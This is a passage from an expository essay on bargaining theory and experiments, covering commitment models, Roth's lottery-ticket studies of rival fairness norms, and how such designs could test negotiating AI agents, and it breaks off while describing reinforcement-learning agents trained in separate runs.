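q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 = (1 − q²)/2.

A side that waits against an attempting opponent gets half if the opponent fails and nothing otherwise, which comes to (1 − q)/2. The full set of payoffs is:

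| | Other side attempts | Other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | (1 − q²)/2 − c | (1 + q)/2 − c |
| Wait | (1 − q)/2 | 1/2 |

With q = 0.5 and no cost, a side whose opponent attempts commitment can expect 0.375 if it also attempts commitment and 0.25 if it waits. If the opponent waits, the side can expect 0.75 from attempting and 0.5 from waiting. Attempting is better in both cases, so both sides do it. They reach impasse with probability q², or 25 per cent, and each expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both waited.

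The cost of attempting, c, can change this. Attempting adds q(1 − q)/2 against an opponent that also attempts and q/2 against one that waits. If c lies between these two values, a side that expects the other to attempt will wait. There is then no impasse if one side attempts while the other waits, but both can also randomise, which gives an impasse rate of (1 − 2c/q)². If c exceeds q/2, both sides wait whatever they expect the other to do. At q = 0.5, the two thresholds are 12.5 and 25 per cent of the sum.

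These results agree with Ellingsen and Miettinen's published article. When commitment has a low cost and attempts can fail, they find that only one outcome survives if players repeatedly rule out choices that are always worse than another, and its probability of impasse is q². If attempts never fail, they find three outcomes. One side takes everything in two of them, and the third, in which players randomise, has a high probability of conflict. The simple game gives the same three, because the lower threshold is zero at q = 1. With a cost of 1 per cent of the sum, the randomised outcome ends in impasse 96 per cent of the time. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only real alternative to such conflict is for one party to have authority over the other.

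The simple game leaves out moderate commitments, which the article allows. Both sides could each commit to half without risking impasse, but a small cost of committing rules this out. If one side commits to half, the other can wait, still get half, and save the cost. But once one side waits, the other does better by committing to claim everything. A small cost therefore eliminates moderate commitments but not commitments to claim everything, while a large cost stops both.

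People may not exploit commitment as fully as such models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports experiments in which a responder could commit in advance to reject low offers. When only the responder could commit, they faced the same incentives as a proposer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Responders used this power but asked for less than proposers did in the ordinary version of the game.

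### If greed makes it harder for the other side to give in

Ellingsen and Miettinen take the probability of a successful commitment as given, whatever the two sides demand. Dutta disputes this assumption. An agent that concedes to a demand for 90 out of 100 gets only 10, so it may prefer impasse if backing down also carries a penalty. An agent that concedes to a demand for 60 gets 40, so the penalty would have to be larger to make it prefer impasse. A bargainer that asks for more therefore gives its opponent less reason to concede, which makes the opponent firmer.

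Suppose the larger buyer's agent demands 90, the smaller buyer's agent demands 60, and either would lose 20 by backing down. The smaller buyer's agent would end up with −10 if it conceded, so it holds firm. The larger buyer's agent would end up with 20, so it concedes. The agent with the more modest demand wins, so each has a reason to undercut the other until their demands are compatible.

Dutta shows that there is no impasse if both sides face the same unknown cost that can take any value from zero to more than the whole sum. Independent costs also lead to agreement if they tend to be at least as high as costs drawn evenly from zero to the whole sum. These results require both sides to learn the costs, with a slight error, before they decide whether to concede. Without the error, there can be several stable ways to resolve a clash, and Dutta gives an example in which impasse returns.

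The result also depends on intermediate costs being possible. If the cost of backing down is always either zero or prohibitive, the size of the demand no longer affects who can concede, and impasse with probability q² is again an equilibrium. If both sides also have the same cost, the impasse rate rises from q² to q, because either both can back down or neither can.

The risk can also vanish if both sides know the costs from the start. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies costs that grow with the size of the concession. In the simplest version, player i loses ki for every unit it concedes. If neither player randomises, their demands always fit exactly in equilibrium, with

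k2/(1 + k1) ≤ x2/x1 ≤ (1 + k2)/k1.

If each side is penalized 1 for every 1 it concedes from its demand, they can agree on any split that gives each side between a third and two thirds. A 70–30 split fails because the side with 30 can gain by demanding 62 instead. It would then refuse to concede to 30, because the penalty would be 32. The other side would concede from 70 to 38, because it would still have 6 left after its own penalty of 32. At 60–40, neither side can gain this way. Higher penalties narrow the range of possible splits, and the side with the higher penalty rate gets more. Doubling player 1's rate, k1, to 2 while player 2's rate, k2, stays at 1 shifts player 1's possible shares to between one half and three quarters.

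When there are many rounds, agreement can be delayed even if the players know the costs. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the players can make new demands whenever both hold firm. They agree at once if they would always renegotiate a plan that was bad for both. Dutta uses this condition to represent bargainers who know each other well. In other equilibria, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time, though there is a limit to how long this can last.

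### Weak and temporary commitments

Two sides can also make incompatible demands in almost every negotiation but hardly ever reach impasse. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studies bargainers whose attempts to commit succeed with a small probability ε. Both attempt to commit to slightly incompatible proposals, and those whose attempts fail then compromise somewhere in between. If each attempt independently succeeds 5 per cent of the time, both sides are stuck in only one negotiation in 400.

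In Tatur's example, a 2015 German wage round, the metalworkers' union asked for 5.5 per cent, employers offered 2.2 and they settled on 3.4. An observer who counted incompatible opening demands would have recorded a clash, even though the two sides reached a deal. The demands still mattered because they set the range for the compromise.

Tatur and Crawford both assume weak commitment. Crawford emphasizes that some risk of impasse remains when q is low, while Tatur emphasizes that this risk shrinks with the square of ε and soon becomes negligible. For a tester who wants to know how much money two agents will lose, the size of the risk matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

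Time limits on commitments can also help. In Miettinen and Perea's model, both sides can commit before every round of alternating offers, but each commitment lapses at the end of the round. They agree immediately. The proposer doesn't commit, and the responder commits to the largest share that leaves the proposer no worse off than waiting. Because the proposer knows this commitment will expire, neither side has to fear a lasting impasse. Miettinen and Perea write that value would be lost if the commitments also bound future rounds.

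In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last for an uncertain time. The negotiators start with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment lapses, so the result is delay instead of permanent impasse. A deadline can turn that delay into an impasse. Suppose each commitment has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in each round, and the deadline doesn't change how the negotiators behave. With a deadline of five rounds, 35 per cent of negotiations would end with both sides still committed. With a deadline of 20 rounds, fewer than 2 per cent would.

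Adding parties makes commitment more dangerous if everyone has a veto. Miettinen and Vanberg consider three or more players who can each commit for one round at a time. If a deal needs unanimous consent, an equilibrium with delay always exists, and one without delay exists only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If the deal can go ahead with one player left out, every equilibrium is efficient, because players compete to be included. Three companies that need all three orders to get a discount are therefore at greater risk of delay than four companies that need any three.

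### Toughness and unclear demands

Rasmusen's model replaces commitment with a level of toughness. Players 1 and 2 choose levels t1 and t2, and player 1's share of any agreement is t1/(t1 + t2). Toughness also raises the chance of breakdown, which in the first example is (t1 + t2)/12. Player 1's expected payoff is

t1/(t1 + t2) − t1/12.

In the only equilibrium, both players choose a toughness of 3. They split the sum equally when they agree, but they fail to agree half the time, so each gets a quarter of the sum on average.

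Making negotiations more robust doesn't necessarily reduce breakdowns. Raising the divisor from 12 to 24 halves the risk at any given level of toughness, but both players become twice as tough, so the breakdown rate stays at 50 per cent. The rate depends on how sharply the risk rises with toughness. In Rasmusen's second example, the risk grows with the k-th power of total toughness, and the equilibrium breakdown rate is 1/(k + 1), or 33 per cent for k = 2 and 17 per cent for k = 5. When the risk rises steeply, a little more toughness adds enough danger that both sides stop at a lower total risk.

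Rasmusen can therefore obtain almost any impasse rate by choosing the breakdown function, and the model doesn't explain where that function comes from. A tester could estimate the function by making an agent gradually tougher and recording how often its negotiations fail. If failures rise slowly, each developer will be tempted to make its agent a little tougher.

Unclear demands can also cause impasse without any commitment. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022), one player claims part of a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the claim after seeing only a noisy signal of it. The claimant can claim more than the whole sum, leaving the responder worse off than with no deal, and would do so if the responder accepted every claim. The responder must therefore reject when the signal looks bad enough, even though in equilibrium the claimant claims exactly the whole sum and the responder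 knows it.

Wolitzky shows that a noisier signal leads to more conflict. If the signal's errors are normally distributed, the equilibrium with the least conflict has a rejection rate of about 2 per cent when the errors' standard deviation is 5 per cent of the sum, about 4.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and about 10 per cent when it is 20 per cent. Cheap talk doesn't help, because a claimant would call its claim modest whether or not it was. If the players meet repeatedly and both see the signal, the responder can deter excessive claims by threatening lasting conflict. Deterrence is much harder if only the responder sees the signal.

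When both sides make claims, each benefits from stating its own demand clearly and seeing the other's poorly. Wolitzky gives the example of a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, which can send precise contracts while paying little attention to counteroffers. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its view of the other's demand unclear, which is part of the noise that causes the conflict.

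### Which assumptions fit software agents

A developer can give a purchasing agent a minimum share in at least two ways, which resemble different models of commitment. The developer can write the minimum into the program that approves contracts, so that nothing the agent says can override it, or put the minimum in the agent's instructions and rely on the language model to follow them.

A minimum written into an agent's program is close to Ellingsen and Miettinen's irrevocable commitment. Whether it holds depends on things unrelated to the other side's demand, such as whether a manager is available to approve an exception. If the saving is worth $100,000 and the minimum holds 99 per cent of the time, it would take a cost of about $495 (0.99 × 0.01/2 of the saving) to deter a developer from attempting commitment against a committed opponent, and changing one number in a settings file costs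 less than that. If both developers reason this way and ask for nearly everything, their agents will fail to agree 98 per cent of the time.

That prediction is probably too pessimistic for companies that deal with each other often, because they would notice the losses and change the settings. It also depends on an uncommitted agent accepting whatever is left. An agent that walks away from unfair offers would make extreme minimums less profitable. The danger is greater in one-off deals with a short deadline, where neither developer sees the other's setting before the deal is lost.

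An instruction in a prompt probably works more like Dutta's continuous costs. A model told to "try hard to get 60" may settle for 55 but refuse 20, so a greedier opponent faces a firmer agent. That would give developers a reason to moderate their demands. But an agent could also yield more readily to an extreme demand, perhaps because it reads the demand as a sign that the opponent won't move. A tester who has recorded the agent's firmness for each pair of demands can check which happens. Dutta's argument applies if firmness rises as the opponent asks for more, and the q² formula is a better guide if firmness stays the same.

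The tester should also check what happens when commitment fails. Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen's players must sometimes back down regardless of what the other side does, even though a person free to choose would hold firm after seeing the other side concede. This objection is weaker for a program that automatically accepts any offer once its minimum is switched off.

Schelling's argument requires the other side to know about the commitment. Two programs could in principle show each other their code or a signed record of their limits, which would be easier to believe than a negotiator's word. Most agents that exchange only messages cannot do this, and any agent can claim a strict limit. An agent that doubts the claim has no reason to give in, so a real but unproven limit can cause an impasse without winning a concession. Proof helps if one side commits first, since the other can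 then adapt, but it comes too late if both have already fixed incompatible limits.

Unclear demands should be less of a problem when agents divide a fixed sum of money, because a number is easy to read. They could matter more when agents negotiate delivery dates, warranties and service levels at once, since an agent may misjudge what a long contract is worth. Wolitzky's model fits best if the other side can also hide unfavourable terms in the contract. A standard format would make demands clearer, but each company would prefer that only the other had to use it.

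Firm agents can reach agreement if their limits are compatible. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen), successful strategies spread through a population that bargains over a sum of known size. The prevailing strategy is to accept half or more and reject anything less. Everyone is then firm, and every negotiation ends in an equal split. More flexible strategies tend to survive when the environment is noisy. If developers copy whichever agents earn the most, firmness could spread without raising the impasse rate, as long as all the agents learn to insist on the same split.

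## Human experiments: rival ideas of a fair split

Alvin Roth's lottery-ticket experiments show what can happen when bargainers insist on different splits. He and his collaborators asked pairs of people to divide lottery tickets when there were two reasonable ways to do it, and controlled who knew enough to argue for each one.

### Dividing lottery tickets

*Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) introduced the design. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player has a personal prize, and each ticket adds one percentage point to that player's chance of winning it. A player who doesn't win gets a smaller prize, usually nothing. If the players don't agree by the deadline, both get the smaller prize.

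When players divide money, Nash's theory predicts different splits for cautious and daring bargainers, and an experimenter can't easily tell which is which. Tickets avoid this problem because players who can win only the prize or nothing want as many tickets as possible, however cautious or daring they are, as Roth explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986). Theories based only on each player's own preferences therefore predict 50 tickets each, regardless of what the prizes are and who knows about them.

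Unequal prizes create a second answer. Suppose one player can win $20 and the other $5. With 50 tickets each, they have equal chances, but their expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. To equalise expected winnings at $4 each, the $20 player must get 20 tickets and the $5 player 80. In general, if the prizes are H and L, with H the larger, the low-prize player's share under equal expected money is

H/(H + L).

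If each player favours the norm that gives them more tickets, the $20 player asks for 50 and the $5 player asks for 80, for a total of 130.

A third norm, maximizing the total gain, would give every ticket to the $20 player. The pair's expected winnings would then be $20, compared with $12.50 at 50–50 and $8 at 20–80. People rarely seem to argue for this norm. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* describes equal money earnings as a consistently powerful focal point, and bargainers in the lottery experiments moved towards equal earnings even though this reduced their joint expected winnings.

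In the 1979 experiment, some pairs had prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, so equal expected money meant 75 tickets for the low-prize player. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that when players knew only their own prizes, the low-prize player got 2.5 fewer tickets than the other on average. When both players knew both prizes, the low-prize player got 34.6 more on average, and the standard deviation of the difference rose from 4.6 tickets to 19.3. Much of that spread came from agreements clustering around two different splits, so the average split of about 67–33 is a poor description of a typical deal.

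To test whether players were responding to the information itself or to what it meant, Roth, Malouf and the psychologist Keith Murnighan stated the prizes in chips, which each player could later exchange for money at a private rate. Knowing the other player's prize in chips allows the same proposals and arguments as knowing it in dollars, so standard theory predicts the same outcome. Yet agreements stayed close to 50–50 when players knew only the chip prizes, and moved towards equal money when they also knew what the chips were worth. Crawford summarises the pattern as a hierarchy of norms in which players equalised money if their shared knowledge allowed it, tickets if it didn't, and chips only as a last resort.

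Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker measured players' attitudes to risk, then had cautious players bargain with bolder ones, using lotteries with three possible payoffs so that caution could affect the outcome. The results moved in the direction theory predicts, but Roth notes that the effects were smaller than some of those caused by competing focal points, at least for prizes of a few dollars.

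### Who knew which prizes

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, aimed to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. In every pair, one player could win $20 and the other $5, and each knew their own prize. The four information conditions ranged from neither player knowing both prizes to both knowing them. Each condition had two versions. In one, both players read the same instructions about who would learn what, which made this common knowledge (each knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on). In the other, players learned only that their opponent might or might not know both prizes.

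The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of bargains that failed in each of the eight cases:

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements fell | Failed, common knowledge | Failed, not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | Around 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | Around 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | Two clusters, 50–50 and 20–80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | Two clusters, 50–50 and 20–80 | 17% | 26% |

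The split depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. When that player knew only the $5 prize, agreements averaged close to 50–50. When the $5 player knew both prizes, the average moved more than halfway towards equal expected money, so the $20 player typically got fewer than 35 tickets on average. What the $20 player knew made little difference, because a $20 player has no reason to bring up a norm that would give them 30 fewer tickets than an even split.

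Average failure rates were lower with common knowledge only when the $5 player knew both prizes. In that case, they averaged 18 per cent with common knowledge and about 30 per cent without it. When the $5 player did not know both prizes, they averaged 17 per cent with it and about 13 per cent without. Roth reports that the two highest rates, 33 and 26 per cent, were significantly above the others, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

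The case with a 33 per cent failure rate shows how two honest people can fail to agree. The $5 player says, truthfully, that the prizes are $5 and $20 and that 80 tickets would be fair. The $20 player doesn't know the other's prize and has good reason to doubt such a convenient claim. The $5 player doesn't know that the doubt is sincere and may take it for a bargaining ploy. The failure rate was 19 per cent when it was common knowledge who knew what, so that the $5 player understood why the $20 player was sceptical.

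Some players used information strategically. When it was common knowledge that only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the $20 prize. Crawford argues that a simple wish to be fair cannot explain this. Many of the $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for 50–50. Crawford suggests that they accepted because 50–50 was the only split both sides could identify, and holding out for another risked losing everything.

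The $5 players who held out for more were not obviously making a mistake either. Without common knowledge, learning both prizes got them better terms but more failures, and Roth found that the two effects cancelled out. By a rough calculation, if they got 65 tickets in each agreement and failed a third of the time, they averaged about 44 tickets per negotiation. When neither player knew both prizes, they got about 50 tickets per agreement and failed 8 per cent of the time, for an average of 46. The $20 players' average fell from about 46 tickets to 23. Judging a bargaining agent only by its own average payoff could therefore miss most of the damage, since firmness that barely lowers that payoff can lose the pair a quarter of what they could have shared.

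### Predicting failures from two focal points

Roth's 1985 chapter *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining* suggests that bargainers look for opening positions that have some special reason to be credible. These positions become focal points for the rest of the negotiation, which can fail if the bargainers don't coordinate on one of them. Crawford describes the model as a demand game in which each player has only two possible demands.

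For prizes of $20 and $5, the $5 player can insist on 80 tickets or concede and ask for 50, while the $20 player can insist on 50 or concede and ask for 20. In the equilibrium where both randomise, insisting and conceding must pay each player the same on average. Let r be the probability that the $20 player insists, and s the probability that the $5 player does. Then

80 × (1 − r) = 50, so r = 30/80 = 0.375;

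50 × (1 − s) = 20, so s = 30/50 = 0.6.

They reach impasse if both insist, which happens in 22.5 per cent of negotiations (0.375 × 0.6). The two fractions have a simple meaning. The $5 player gives up 30 of 80 tickets by conceding, and the $20 player gives up 30 of 50. The predicted impasse rate is the product of these two proportional losses, so it rises quickly as the focal points move apart:

| Prizes | Equal-money split | Total of the rival claims | Predicted impasse rate |
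|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 50–50 | 100 | 0% |
| $5 and $7.50 | 60–40 | 110 | 3.3% |
| $5 and $15 | 75–25 | 125 | 16.7% |
| $5 and $20 | 80–20 | 130 | 22.5% |
| $5 and $45 | 90–10 | 140 | 35.6% |

The 60–40 row shows the purchasing agents' dispute over their joint saving. Its clash rate is one in thirty, the same as in their randomised equilibrium.

The prediction at first seems to fit the data. In the four cases where the $5 player knew both prizes, the observed rates averaged 24 per cent, close to the predicted 22.5. In equilibrium, the $5 player also averages 50 tickets whether it insists or concedes, which fits Roth's finding that pressing for more neither helped nor hurt these players.

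But the close match is partly luck. With only one focal point, the model predicts no failures, but Roth and Murnighan observed failure rates between 8 and 20 per cent. If the cause of those failures was also present when there were two focal points, the combined prediction rises to about 34 per cent, higher than all four observed rates. The model also leaves out common knowledge, although when the $5 player knew both prizes, failures were much rarer with common knowledge than without it.

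The prediction depends on what happens if both players concede. In the demand game they get the 50 and 20 tickets they asked for, and 30 go to waste. This would happen in a quarter of negotiations, but people exchanging offers would probably notice the spare tickets and share them. If they split the spare tickets equally, ending with 65 and 35, conceding becomes more attractive and the predicted impasse rate falls below 10 per cent.

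Crawford judges that Roth's equilibria predict failure rates close to those observed across the experiments, but adds that a more comprehensive 1988 experiment showed the equilibria don't fully explain how the rates vary. The model is most useful for its qualitative prediction that a wider gap between the rival norms leads to more failures. A tester who wants a failure rate for two particular agents has to measure how often each one insists.

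### Rival norms without many failures

Some bargainers agree almost every time even when two norms are available. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen had ten pairs divide 60 poker chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. The players sat at the same table and knew all the values. An equal split of the chips would have paid them 30 and 60 cents. Roth and Malouf recount that all ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, which paid each player 40 cents. Every pair gave up 10 cents of joint earnings for equality.

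Bargaining face to face may explain this unanimity. In Roth and Malouf's own 1982 experiment, anonymous players at computer terminals again divided chips that they could exchange for money. In one condition, players had full information, and a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. Agreements in this condition varied widely. Of the 41 that wasted no chips, 37 lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money, inclusive.

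Failures were nevertheless rare. Twelve pairs played four games each in that condition. The two-focal-point model predicts that about 17 per cent of those 48 games, or roughly eight, would fail, but the whole experiment had only seven failures in 184 games. Roth and Malouf found no significant differences between conditions. Anonymity and rival norms were therefore not enough to produce the failure rates seen with $20 and $5 prizes.

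Several features might explain the difference. The players were dividing certain money, each had at most $3 at stake, and the computer displayed the value of each proposal on a graph. In the full-information games, both players could therefore see how far a deal was from equal money without relying on each other's claims. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which feature mattered most.

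Unequal outcomes don't cause failures by themselves. In two further lottery games from the same article, both players could win $10 and got $5 otherwise. In one game, the rules capped player 1 at 60 tickets and player 2 at 30, so each could have the maximum without taking anything from the other. All 19 pairs agreed, 17 of them on 60 and 30, even though this gave player 1 twice as many tickets. In the other game, the players could share up to 90 tickets, with player 2 capped at 40. They had to choose among many efficient splits, and four of the 19 pairs failed to agree. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but the difference is what one would expect if having to choose between rival splits causes failures.

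### When a small difference in payoffs defeats a label

Labels can also serve as focal points. If two people must go to the same building without talking, and one building is famous, they will probably both go there. Schelling thought such cues would still work when the players prefer different outcomes, as long as failing to coordinate would be much worse for them than accepting the outcome they like less.

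Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well salient labels help people coordinate when their interests conflict. In their Chicago Skyscrapers Game, people imagined playing with an unknown University of Chicago student, and each player chose which of two places to go to (instructions in the web appendix). People often coordinated on the salient label when both places paid the same, but the label lost much of its effect and failures became common when one player earned even slightly more at one place and the other player at the other.

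The article suggests an explanation based on level-k thinking, in which people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. Suppose the simplest player goes to the place where it would earn more. A player who thinks one step ahead expects this and goes to the opponent's favourite place. If both players think one step ahead, they miss each other because each goes to the other's favourite. If both think two steps ahead, they also miss each other, because each expects the other to give way and goes to its own favourite. They meet only if one thinks exactly one step further than the other. A tiny difference in payoffs is enough to start this reasoning, because it gives players something to think about besides the label.

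Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) also found labels less powerful when players prefer different outcomes. But failures in a meeting game are not a reliable guide to impasse in division games. Suppose that meeting at one building pays player 1 $101 and player 2 $100, and that meeting at the other reverses the payoffs. If both players randomise in equilibrium, they miss each other about half the time. If the same players instead divide $201 by each demanding $101 or $100, each demands $101 about once in a hundred times in the randomised equilibrium, so their demands are incompatible about once in 10,000 times.

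Unlike the meeting game, the demand game has a safe option. A player who asks for $100 gets it whatever the other player does, while neither building in the meeting game is safe if the other player might go elsewhere. If both players give way, they leave only $1 unclaimed in the demand game but fail to meet in the meeting game. Small conflicts of interest should therefore do less harm to agents that divide a sum than to agents that must pick the same supplier or technical standard. But an agent that reasons two steps ahead could still insist on the extra dollar every time because it expects its opponent to give way, and it would clash with any opponent that reasons the same way.

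The experiments also differ in how much players can do before the result is final. Roth's bargainers exchanged messages and could revise their offers, so they could notice a conflict and resolve it. Players in a simultaneous game have no such chance, so a few minutes of negotiation might have prevented some of their failures. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of this research, explains why experimenters often accept that limitation. Changing a label doesn't change the payoffs, so any change in behaviour must come from the label, whereas an equal or efficient split may attract players simply because they like it.

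### Promises and precedents

Past agreements can create rival norms even between people in otherwise similar positions. Gächter and Riedl, for example, studied bargainers whose entitlements came from earlier arrangements. Some experiments give the two sides reference shares that together fit within a larger sum, then make them divide a smaller one. At least one side has to accept less than it felt entitled to, and an equal split remains a competing norm.

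The two purchasing agents could face the same difficulty. Suppose their companies expected to save 100 and had agreed on 60 for the larger buyer and 40 for the smaller, but the supplier then raises its price and the saving falls to 80. Cutting both shares in proportion gives 48 and 32, sharing the shortfall equally gives 50 and 30, and ignoring the old agreement gives 40 each. If the larger buyer's agent asks for 50 and the smaller buyer's agent asks for 40, their demands total 90, which is more than the 80 available, even though each has chosen a recognised way of dividing the loss. The earlier agreement would have prevented a clash if the saving had stayed at 100, but it can make a clash over 80 more likely if it leaves both sides with a claim they consider theirs.

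One complication in these experiments, according to the review, is that bargainers may insist on an old share either because they expect the other side to recognise it or because they believe it is right. Both motives can lead to the same opening demand, but bargainers with the first motive give way more easily once the other side rejects the precedent.

In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) created precedents in the laboratory. The lottery prizes were $40 and $10, so the focal splits were again 50–50 and 20–80. Both players stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each player could repeat their own demand or accept what the other's demand left them. This second choice was a direct test of firmness.

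Each person played 25 games. The slides *Nash Bargaining* report that people in two of the three groups played the first 15 against a computer they believed was another person. In one of these two groups, the computer taught both sides to expect 20–80. It demanded 75 to 80 tickets from the $40 players and never gave way, but it accepted as few as 20 from the $10 players. In the other, it taught them to expect 50–50. The remaining ten games were against other people in the same group, and each player could see how the other had fared in the last five training games.

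According to Roth, the results support the idea that information about prizes affects bargaining by changing what bargainers expect the other side to find credible. The review also cites the experiment as evidence that a split can persist once players have learned it. Two groups with the same prizes and information can therefore settle into different customs, and a person trained in one group would be poorly prepared for an opponent from the other.

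In a related experiment, *Focal Points and Bargaining*, people played the Nash demand game repeatedly and saw a graphic display of how the whole population had played so far. People can all learn the same custom from such a display, but two populations that never see each other's results can't learn a shared custom this way.

### Fairness that happens to favour one's own side

Bargainers don't always choose between norms impartially. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others have studied self-serving judgements of fairness, in which people sincerely come to see the split that benefits them as the fair one. Their sincerity could make the problem worse, since someone who thinks a demand is fair may be less willing to drop it than someone who is bluffing.

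A modest bias on each side can make clashes much more common. Suppose each purchasing agent is equally likely to adopt "by contribution" or "equally", whichever company it represents. They clash over the original saving of 100 only if the larger buyer's agent chooses contribution and the smaller buyer's agent chooses equality, which happens 25 per cent of the time. If each agent picks the norm that favours its own side 80 per cent of the time, they clash 64 per cent of the time.

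The lottery experiments can't cleanly separate this bias from deliberate strategy. A $5 player who asks for 80 tickets may believe that equal money is fair, or may just be using the best argument available. The $20 players who hid their prizes look strategic, because they seem to have understood which argument the information would support. To separate bias from strategy, an experimenter can ask people what split they consider fair before telling them which side they will represent, and ask again afterwards. If their answers shift towards their own side even when they have nothing to gain by persuading anyone, strategy is an unlikely explanation.

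### Using the designs to test AI agents

A tester can give AI agents the same lottery game and vary the prizes to control how far the rival norms diverge. With equal prizes, equal tickets and equal money both mean a 50–50 split, so any incompatible demands must have another cause. Raising one prize while holding the other fixed moves the equal-money split away from 50–50 in known steps. Hiding the prizes should stop agents from arguing for equal money, without changing the number of tickets or the payoff from failure. The useful measure is how much incompatibility increases when prizes are both unequal and known, compared with the other three combinations.

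An agent's solo demands in both roles show which norm it follows. With prizes of $20 and $5, an agent that asks for 50 when it has the larger prize and 80 when it has the smaller is switching norms to suit itself. Asking the agent a neutral question about the fair split before it learns its role gives a baseline for measuring that switch.

The tester would be wise to change the numbers, since a language model may have read about the original experiments and learned what their participants did. With prizes of $18 and $7, the equal-money split is 28–72 and the rival claims of 50 and 72 add up to 122. The tester should also check separately that the agent can work out this split, because an agent that asks for 50 through an arithmetic mistake needs a different remedy from one that rejects equal money on principle. As another check, the tester could state the prizes in tokens with a private exchange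 rate. An agent that then tries to equalise token winnings is following the numbers in the prompt more closely than people did.

A tester can turn the eight cases in Roth and Murnighan's experiment directly into prompts for agents that can negotiate. The tester gives each agent its private information, then tells both agents either who has received what information or only that the other may know both prizes. The most important case is the one where only the low-prize agent knows both prizes and neither agent knows what the other has been told, because people failed to agree most often in that case. An agent with confidential cost figures from its operator could be in much the same position if it makes a true claim that the other side cannot verify.

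Human failure rates are a useful comparison for such tests, but models may not fail in the same cases. A tester needs about 115 independent negotiations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17 and 33 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Covering all eight cases would take about 900 negotiations for every pair of agents, so it makes sense to start with the solo demands and run the full set only for pairs whose demands are often incompatible.

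## Reinforcement-learning agents trained apart

Roth's bargainers could see a disagreement coming and revise their offers. A software agent may be unable to do so if it has only practised with a partner that shares its idea of a fair outcome. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, appears to be the first direct demonstration of this problem. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. They used methods known for producing cooperation, but when they paired agents from separate training runs, some pairs failed because each agent was trying to cooperate in a different way. Kris Cao and others had already trained agents to negotiate but, according to the draft, hadn't tested agents from separate runs against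 each other.

### When impartial norms disagree

In one of their games, two players choose B or S at the same time, round after round. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing, which represents an impasse.

Matching on B and matching on S are both equilibria, and switching from either one to the other leaves one player worse off. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several such equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. The problem is asymmetric if swapping the players' payoffs in some outcome produces a pair that the game doesn't offer. This game is asymmetric because one outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, but no outcome gives them the reverse.

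A welfare function gives each outcome a score that depends on both players' payoffs. An agent can use one as a fairness norm by aiming for the outcome with the highest score. The function is impartial if the score stays the same when the players swap payoffs. Here are the scores from three impartial functions, including scores for a public coin toss between B and S, which pays 3 and 1.5 on average:

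| Norm | Both choose B | Both choose S | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain (sum of payoffs) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Worst-off player (smaller payoff) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash's product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Player 1 can therefore insist on B and player 2 on S, each with an impartial argument. To compromise, both agents would have to accept a third norm.

The conflict disappears if the players' payoffs are 3 and 2 under B, and 2 and 3 under S. The players still want different outcomes, but choosing between B and S with a fair coin gives each of them 2.5 on average without reducing the total. That solution is acceptable under every impartial norm, provided both players can see the same coin. Impartiality can also rule out bad demands in asymmetric games. If one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, player 2 prefers the second, but no impartial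 norm supports it.

### How the agents learned to cooperate

One of the training methods was LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own reward and treats the other player's strategy as fixed. A LOLA learner takes into account that the other player is learning too. It adjusts its strategy θ1 to increase

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

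where V1 is its own expected reward, θ2 is the other player's current strategy and Δθ2 is the change an ordinary learner would make next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this tends to produce tit-for-tat, in which each player cooperates as long as the other does. Nobody tells a LOLA agent which fairness norm to follow.

The other method builds tit-for-tat on a welfare function that the developer chooses. The agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises the function and a punishment strategy that minimises the other player's reward. It cooperates until it detects that the other player has defected, then punishes for a limited time. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to maximise total gain and others to maximise total gain minus a penalty for inequality.

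They tested both methods in four games. Two were social dilemmas, which tempt each player to exploit the other but have one obvious way to cooperate:

- the repeated prisoner's dilemma;
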